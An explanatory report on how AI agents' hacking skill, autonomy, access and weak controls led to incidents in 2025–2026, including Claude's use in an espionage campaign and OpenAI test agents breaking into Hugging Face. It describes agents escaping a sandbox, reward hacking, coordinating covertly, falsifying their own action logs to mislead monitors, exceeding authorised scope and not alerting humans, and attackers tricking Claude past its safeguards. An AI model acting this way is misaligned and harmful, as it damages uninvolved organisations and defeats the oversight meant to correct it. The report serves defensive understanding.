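# How autonomy and weak controls turn AI cyber capability into real security incidents

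## Why capability, autonomy and access matter together

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it, read the reply and add a meeting to the calendar. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note that designers intend such systems to run without continuous human intervention, on goals as loose as "minimise downtime for this server".

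The models inside these agents have also become good at breaking into computers. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late that autumn, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Meanwhile, 70 percent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49 percent could audit every action an agent took, according to Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026).

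In 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into, altered or destroyed real systems they were not authorised to access. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One explanation is that such incidents happen only when several properties of an agent coincide.

### The argument in four steps

On this account an agent causes a security incident when all of the following hold:

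1. The model can break into systems. It can find weaknesses in them and use those weaknesses to get in.
2. It acts without a person approving each step.
3. It can reach real systems, or it holds or can find credentials that open them.
4. No independent control stops it in time.

Take away any one of these and this particular route to harm closes, or so the argument goes.

Access depends on credentials and permissions. Credentials are what a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a secret key. Permissions are what a system then lets that identity do. A hotel key card is a credential, and the doors it opens are its permissions. Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so a guest's card opens one bedroom and perhaps the gym. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples that break this rule: a calendar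 bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that an agent's ability to reach a system does not mean that anyone has authorised it to go there. A task's scope is the set of systems and actions that its owner has authorised. To enforce that scope, somebody has to turn it into network routes and permissions that software checks; writing it into the agent's instructions is not enough. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a British government test in which agents acted on the live internet without escaping from anything, and their available capability was "simply broader" than their intended authority.

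A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harmful action. It may be an approval step, a monitor or a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems. A monitor on a machine that the agent can take over is not "independent" in the sense of the fourth condition, and two barriers that rely on the same software are closer to one barrier. One reason to want several controls is that any of them may contain a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker when someone uses it, so a control can seem sound when it isn't. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs multiple overlapping controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

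Timing matters just as much. Hugging Face's own software detected the July attack but did not alert a person fast enough. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln called this "the exact gap between seeing and stopping".

The closest published argument to the four steps is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry from OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software security risks. OWASP traces damaging actions by AI systems to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. The entry ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list and third in the 2026 edition, as Akamai noted. OWASP's version is looser than the four-step argument because it attributes the damage to "one or more of" these excesses, so one can be enough. Raftari, who compared incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, comes closer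 to requiring a combination. Raftari found that no single capability explained the OpenAI case. The risk came from combining command-line access, a shared software service, shared credentials, reachable networks and a large allowance of computation, so a reviewer who checked each separately might have approved them all.

### Why one factor alone usually does little harm

A model that is highly skilled at hacking but has no tools can only produce text, which somebody then has to act on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes high capability from high autonomy, and treats limits on autonomy and limits on access as separate controls. It also lists exceptions: a malicious user can exploit a system that has little autonomy, a well-meaning user can follow bad advice, and other software can act on a model's output even when the model has no direct access to anything. In these cases,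 people or other programs supply the autonomy or access that the model lacks.

The hardest systems to control combine autonomy with intelligence and generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the robotic lawn mower as an example of autonomy alone. It works all day unsupervised and is easy to control because it can do nothing else. Even a self-driving car that drove better than any human would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because its abilities are so narrow.

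Access on its own is also common. A nightly backup program may hold credentials for almost every file in a company, but it makes the same copies each night, and the main risk is that someone will steal its credentials. An agent that interprets requests adds another risk, because someone can ask it to misuse its access. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which record traffic in and out of the network, because its permissions allow it to.

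That scenario shows a weakness in the four steps, because the agent needed no hacking skill. When an organisation has already given an agent access to its systems, that access and the agent's autonomy may be enough to do damage. Cyber capability matters most when the agent starts outside a system, or inside a sandbox, and has to get past a barrier.

Published risk scales put different factors first. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from those that give a fixed response to a request ("minimal risk") to those that plan, act and learn continuously ("very high risk"). The government agencies say that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent "directly determine the level of risk". Neither scale works well alone. A fully autonomous agent can do little damage if it can only read a folder of public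 documents, while a much simpler agent with authority to make payments can empty an account.

### Why developers test models with the safeguards off

Several of the best-documented incidents began in tests of hacking skill. A common format is the capture-the-flag test, a security exercise in which the player must break into a target and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the model is given a fictional scenario and told that the flag is on another machine in the network, but not which method to use to retrieve it.

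A commercial model might well refuse an ordinary customer who asked it to do this. Part of the reason is the safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Another part is safety training, which changes how the main model itself tends to respond. Developers can remove either. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

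Developers test models without some safeguards to find out the most the models can do. If a classifier blocks the attempt, a low score shows that the classifier works but not how skilled the model is, and a developer needs to know that to decide how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI gives this reason for running its hacking tests without production classifiers. Some outside testers also lower the safeguards "to measure underlying capability", according to a post on third-party evaluations by OpenAI (2026). Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the practice "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* and said the industry had done it for years. He thought the models had now become strong enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.

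Such a test deliberately sets up most of the four conditions. Testers give a capable model an attack to carry out, leave it to work alone and remove a layer of control. Containment keeps the agent away from real systems, and Anthropic accepts that testing this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic later judged that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It added that isolation is one of several layers, and that its model Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

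The agents that customers use have more safeguards than those in tests. Incidents from tests are therefore a better guide to what an attacker could get from a model after bypassing those safeguards than to how customers' agents will behave.

### Risk before and after controls

*Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as the risk an organisation faces before its management takes specific action to change its severity. NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion that remains after security measures. For the calendar bot, the inherent risk includes leaking every meeting in the company. Restricting the bot to one user's calendar leaves the much smaller residual risk of leaking that person's appointments.

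A test with the safeguards off is an attempt to measure the part of inherent risk that comes from the model's skill. Residual risk is harder to estimate because it also depends on how well the controls work, and a zero-day in a sandbox makes the estimate wrong without anybody noticing.

Lowering the residual risk takes money and time. Staff have to build the sandboxes, read the alerts and approve the actions. Approval steps are especially awkward because agents are meant to save that labour. Failed controls also disrupt work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and the models derived from it. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The government agencies also advise organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

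Some of the losses fall on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, and in one of Anthropic's incidents the model took credentials from a security company that, according to Anthropic, it did not know existed. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Liability law could correct for that. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argued in The Next Web that whoever operates an agent is "fully liable" for a break-in and will rarely recover the money from the model's vendor. No court had yet tested the point for evaluations like these.

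### A new kind of threat, or old failures with a new actor

In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for an AI system that could run a hacking campaign from start to finish by itself, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or a state. To qualify, a system would have to do work that now takes a team of experienced hackers several months and around a million dollars. The institute's researchers argue in Just Security that a shortage of skilled people limits attackers today. They point to Russian operations against Ukraine, which became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as the initial technical resources ran out. A HACCA would loosen that limit, because many copies could attack targets across a whole industry in parallel.

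They also worry that operators could lose control of such a system, since software designed to survive an enemy's defences would also be good at resisting its owner's attempts to switch it off. Based on current trends, they think HACCAs could be feasible before the end of the decade, though they concede that such projections have obvious limits. The intrusion at Hugging Face doesn't meet the definition because it lasted days rather than months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University nonetheless called it "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in cyber operations.

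Other specialists saw familiar mistakes in the same intrusion. Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar was impressed by the agent's endurance but told reporters that the episode was "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The Next Web reported that security researchers called the techniques old and the attack noisy. A commentary on WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, attributed the intrusion to a human failure to control the agents. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the word "rogue" for a similar reason, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He told Scientific American that hacking another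 company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that agents can raise the risk without inventing any new kind of attack because they reduce the resources an attack requires. An agent can try thousands of ways in without tiring, and only one has to work. Shea-Blymyer also took a middle position in later remarks reported by The Next Web. He said that in several cases the agents had found the front door open, and that such holes are now so easy to find that an AI system can "accidentally discover them". OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", but in the same report calls their abilities a critical shift.

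Much of the disagreement is about which of the four conditions to work on. People who worry about HACCAs expect capability and autonomy to keep rising until today's controls no longer work. Those who see the incidents as ordinary security failures focus on access and controls, and recommend remedies that are decades old: narrow permissions, separated networks and alerts that someone responds to. The government agencies tend to favour these older remedies and want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They also warn that the tools and standards for agents are still immature.

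## Attackers use AI agents to carry out intrusions, 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Over the next ten days, the company traced an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), "a handful" of the break-ins succeeded.

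The attackers deliberately gave a capable model tools, targets and the freedom to work alone, so this was not a case of someone losing control of an agent. Anthropic's safeguards were the remaining obstacle, and the attackers got past them for long enough to launch the campaign.

### What the agent did and what people decided

The attackers built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and assigned them to copies of Claude. Claude did these jobs using hacking tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers. The program tracked the results and moved the operation from one stage to the next.

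| Stage | The agent's work | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services, for several targets at once | Very little |
| Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Spreading through the network | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
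| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each step so that work could resume or another team could take over | None |

Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign, and they were quick. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The agent had created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the data before the operator reviewed the work, so the approval seems to have settled what the group would keep.

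Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure covers only the work of carrying out the intrusions. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the figure may leave out time people spent planning or building the framework elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how much each task matters, and choosing whom to attack matters more than almost anything else in the table, though it takes very little effort.

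### How the attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards

Companies often pay security firms to attack their systems and report the vulnerabilities they find. The commands in such a test can be identical to those in a crime, and the difference is whether the owner agreed. GTG-1002's operators exploited this ambiguity by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Claude's safety training should have led it to refuse an attack, but it could not check their story.

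The framework made the deception easier to sustain by giving each copy of Claude a narrow task, such as testing whether a password worked, without the context that would have shown its purpose. A check that examines one request at a time has little basis for flagging such a task.

The model's refusals failed to stop the campaign. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected it because the activity went on for so long, but by then the group had already entered some organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

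The attackers did use approval steps, but these did not protect the victims. An approval step restrains an agent only as much as the approver wants, and these operators used theirs to check whether the attack was worth continuing.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which took back some of the labour they had saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

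### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers found the report hard to assess. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which investigators usually provide when they describe an intrusion. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne listed them first among the missing details in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. CyberScoop reported that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticized their absence and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf.

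Others doubted the story itself. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* was less skeptical and described the campaign as something many practitioners had expected sooner or later.

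Anthropic's web summary at first gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still faster than people can work.

Anthropic had said in the original report that it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have helped the victims, but it gave outside critics nothing to check. In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) described GTG-1002's set-up more fully in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They in effect agreed with Beaumont about the techniques. The group used 30 of them, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. They thought the group stood out because its agent chained the techniques together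 and decided what to do next.

Tentler's doubt is harder to justify now that other companies have also found attackers running agents, in some cases without Anthropic's models. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because the 80 to 90 percent figure still depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

### An unattended agent in Thailand's finance ministry

Files that an attacker carelessly left exposed gave a better look at the attacker's AI agent. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, the security company Hunt.io found the 585 files in three publicly accessible folders on a server in Hong Kong. They included attack code, stolen credentials and logs of the agent working inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io and the journalist and security researcher Bob Diachenko alerted the Thai authorities on 15 July, then waited a week before publishing *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted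 With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026).

The agent was Hermes, an open-source program released that February. Hermes can prompt a person for approval before it runs a potentially dangerous command, but the operator had turned those prompts off with a setting called "YOLO" mode.

Five log files record some of what the agent then did. It ran a script that searches a computer for ways to gain higher privileges, listed the services and files it could see, and went through a web folder containing personnel records dating back to 2012. Hunt.io concluded that Hermes "largely" drove the attack, but the logs show the agent only surveying systems after somebody had broken in. Hunt.io could not establish how the attacker first got in, and it found no evidence that any files had left the network.

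Hermes did this work unattended, but with considerable human direction. A person had to choose the ministry and set the agent to work on it. Judging by the logs, the operator also told the agent which folder to list and supplied a customised version of the privilege-searching script. The server also held 62 malicious programs for controlling Windows and Linux machines, and scripts containing the names of the ministry's internal computers. Hunt.io saw all this as evidence of significant preparation against a single target. The files don't allow an estimate of the AI's share of the work, like Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent, but they are consistent with a campaign that a person planned and partly delegated.

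Much of the attack code relied on old weaknesses: software flaws with public identifiers from 2017 and 2021, administration pages that still used default passwords, and a database service that accepts any password by default. Updating or replacing the old software, changing the default passwords and setting the database to check credentials would have blocked those routes for both human attackers and agents.

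Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker running Hermes, this time with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent had exposed the operation by starting a file server in its own home directory. In both investigations, researchers learned the details because of a mistake, so the public record probably overrepresents careless operators. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private machines and keeps the files private would leave no logs with a model provider and much less for researchers to find.

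### Less labour and more speed

Taiwan's government confirmed in August 2026 that hackers had attacked its agencies the month before using both manual work and AI agents, according to Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The day before, the Israeli security company Dream had described a campaign against an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream counted 85 compromised government accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records in four days, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*. Dream called the agents autonomous, but Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that there was "still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

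Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows most clearly what that person gains from the agents. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly involved in European politics, and broke into at least 14. A criminal thought to belong to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

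A suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to automate a different task, rewriting malware to evade detection. Attackers normally have to rebuild their malware once security companies learn to recognise it, which is one of the few burdens defenders can impose on them. This group's agents monitored whether the malware was being detected and repeatedly rewrote it until security products stopped recognising it. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

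The attackers in these hacking operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's more widely available models, rather than its strongest ones. None of the operations relied on an entirely new technique.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and most attackers work less ambitiously. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network after breaking in. But the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second, though the increase may partly reflect better detection.

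Anthropic also cautions that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step. This limits what the four-step argument can explain, since a determined attacker can direct whatever steps the agent can't handle alone. For such an attacker, autonomy mainly reduces the number of skilled people and hours an intrusion needs, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small to justify the effort. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that the cost of a capable intrusion had "fallen off a cliff", while the cost of defending a company had not changed.

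In all these cases the operator wanted the harm. Claude broke Anthropic's rules, but it did so on its operators' instructions. When the agents made mistakes, by inventing credentials or exposing a server, they harmed the attackers. At Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's test agents carried out an intrusion that nobody had ordered. These cases also differ from those in which an outsider takes over an agent that the victim installed.

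Companies that supervise their own agents more closely therefore gain little protection from this threat, because the attacker runs the agent and can switch off its approval prompts, as the operator in Thailand did. The remaining controls are those of the model provider, if one is monitoring use, and the victim's own passwords, patches and alerts.

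## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. Hundreds of the agents being tested got out onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's production servers, and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI did not discover that the agents were its own until 20 July.

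### The test and its package service

The agents were taking a test called *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Its 898 tasks use real flaws in the Linux operating system, in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and in 161 other software projects. Each task gives an agent a flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program. The agent has to go further and run its own commands on the target, then retrieve a flag it could not otherwise read.

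To pass, the agent must also satisfy a judge, a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks that the first one used the assigned flaw and not an easier route. When Wang and colleagues gave seven models two hours per task, the best model solved 157 tasks. Some tasks have no solution, because not every real flaw can be exploited. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

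OpenAI ran each agent in a container, a closed-off workspace with no direct internet connection. Programming work often needs packages, ready-made code that people normally download from public sites. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from the internet, stores them and distributes them. The agents were allowed to connect to Artifactory, which could connect to the internet, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that this permitted connection became a path to the internet.

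Artifactory was also a weak point because all the containers shared one copy of it. This made it the only place where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave things for each other.

Agents had already taken administrator control of Artifactory in late June. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, after heavy agent traffic brought it down, and restarted the tests the next day with tens of thousands of agents. Most of the agents that later joined the attack ran an unreleased research model. About 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, without its usual safety classifiers.

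### The agents reach the internet and find each other

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page through the rebuilt Artifactory. The general technique is called server-side request forgery, in which someone who can't reach a site directly gets a server to send the request instead. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, using a zero-day vulnerability. No second barrier limited where Artifactory itself could connect. The release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

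Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the main message board to a single agent with an impossible task. The agent noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory's store, and that other agents could see the folder names. Anyone with permission to install packages could create these folders. Late on 8 July, the agent created one and used the folder's name to ask the others for ideas.

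Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could calculate the correct flag without hacking its target. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on the judge, so the agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to disqualify them. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its own flag, because the flag would appear in its record before any legitimate exploit did.

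So the agents tried to fool a judge that wasn't there. Some tried to replace their targets with versions that were easier to break. Others tried to alter the records of their own actions or tamper with the scoring. One agent, which had inherited the founder's notes and a larger computing allowance, sent out hundreds of assignments. The group developed rules for when to hold off or veto an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

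For several of these projects, agents close to the end of their allowance volunteered for experiments that might crash their own container or ruin their own target, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent with plenty of allowance left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after reasoning that its chances were already close to zero.

The agents made the most progress on falsifying records. By 11 July, they could make a record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, and all the fakes were small, obvious tests. The trick couldn't erase earlier entries, and the steps to set it up stayed visible. Still, an agent may be able to falsify the record that people use to monitor it.

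### From leaked passwords to Hugging Face's servers

Artifactory gave the agents only clumsy access to the internet, and on 9 July they found a better route. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was running a public application for CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark. The application didn't require users to log in, and the agents found a way to take full control of the container it ran in. From then on, they used the container as their base for the whole campaign, according to Hugging Face's forensic summary, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Modal's own systems were not compromised, and the damage was limited to that customer's container.

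By then some agents had begun to think that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 access tokens, which work like passwords for software, in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. The tokens belonged to ordinary users and nobody had cancelled them, so the agent did not have to exploit a software flaw at this step. It checked that the accounts could upload files and posted the tokens on the message board.

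Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset built to exploit the way Hugging Face processes files. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded files to display part of their contents. One server followed instructions in this untrusted file and returned some of its own internal settings, including credentials for the production systems. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in.

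At 16:07 UTC that afternoon, an agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server by exploiting a second flaw in the same data-processing software. The software treated part of a dataset's description as code and ran it outside any sandbox. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these servers, known as workers. They controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, from which each worker collected new instructions every five seconds.

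The agents spread from the workers by using permissions that Hugging Face had granted to its own software. One agent gained full control of the machine beneath a worker. Another used a worker's account to read a secret belonging to the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines run as a unit). A program that reads datasets has no obvious need for that secret, so narrower permissions would probably have stopped this step. Agents had administrator-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after the first command.

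The agents also found the key to Hugging Face's private network, which should have protected the company's source code even after the agents had compromised the workers. They used the key to enrol their base at Modal as a company machine, and early on 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent then proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code under a bland, misleading title. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached the live service.

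The attack had already passed its peak. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process shut the agents down, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. Hugging Face revoked the remaining access the next day.

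All four conditions in the argument about capability, autonomy, access and controls were present, but skill mattered more at some points than at others. The agents needed skill to get through Artifactory and into the workers, where they found unfixed flaws. In between, they relied on leaked tokens and an application without a login, and afterwards on overly broad permissions, all of which a less capable attacker could have used.

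### OpenAI's own cluster, 19 July

Six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, other agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, though the earlier agents left tools behind for the later ones.

On 13 July, agents used another zero-day in Artifactory to steal its signing key, which Artifactory uses to confirm that an access pass is genuine. They left a copy of the key in a part of Artifactory's store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found that copy during another test and used the key, which still worked, to make themselves administrators.

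The same day, agents broke out of Artifactory's container onto the machine running it by exploiting a publicly known Linux flaw that a software update might have fixed. They gained control of the whole cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the test infrastructure to the internet. A monitoring alert at 12:03 UTC prompted the investigation. According to OpenAI's log, an agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

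### The size of the attack

| Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board, 8–13 July | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they posted | More than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Actions reconstructed from logs, 9–13 July | About 17,600 | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier on Security |
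| Hugging Face production workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |

The 700 agents include those that did preparatory work, such as searching for leaked credentials, as well as those that ran code on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions covers only those it could recover, mostly from logs the agents had left on their base at Modal. That is about 25 actions per agent, and many of the agents worked for days, so the full total must be far higher.

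noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, up from 1,135 the day before. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face thought the agents were dangerous because they could test many routes and quickly replace those that failed.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents broke in because they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That makes the intrusion a case of reward hacking, meaning the agents tried to score well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. Hugging Face also concluded, from its own logs, that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions.

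Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it could list several motives for each agent, it listed the scorer for 97 and solutions or records for 89.

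The split between 60 and 30 percent is uncertain. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, and an agent that wanted to read someone else's test record might have had either goal. Their explanation still fits the earlier events better. The agents could already calculate their flags, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use. They lacked a way to get a suspicious answer past the judge.

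On both accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test. The difference between the accounts matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have deterred an agent that was looking for the scorer.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added that its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue."

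A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning tricking a person into helping. According to Fortune, whenever agents sent Hugging Face's cloud services a destructive command, they sent it as a dry run, which simulates the action without performing it. But this restraint almost never extended to stopping the intrusion. In all the records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human, and none did.

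### How much the outside investigation could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from what they published. Their review did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

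Their access grew as they asked for more. On the second visit, they still had only about 285 records, which covered around 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a bit over 90 percent of what the agents did on the message board. They couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The investigation's biggest weakness is that most of the analysis was done by AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators used these agents because many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

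The investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

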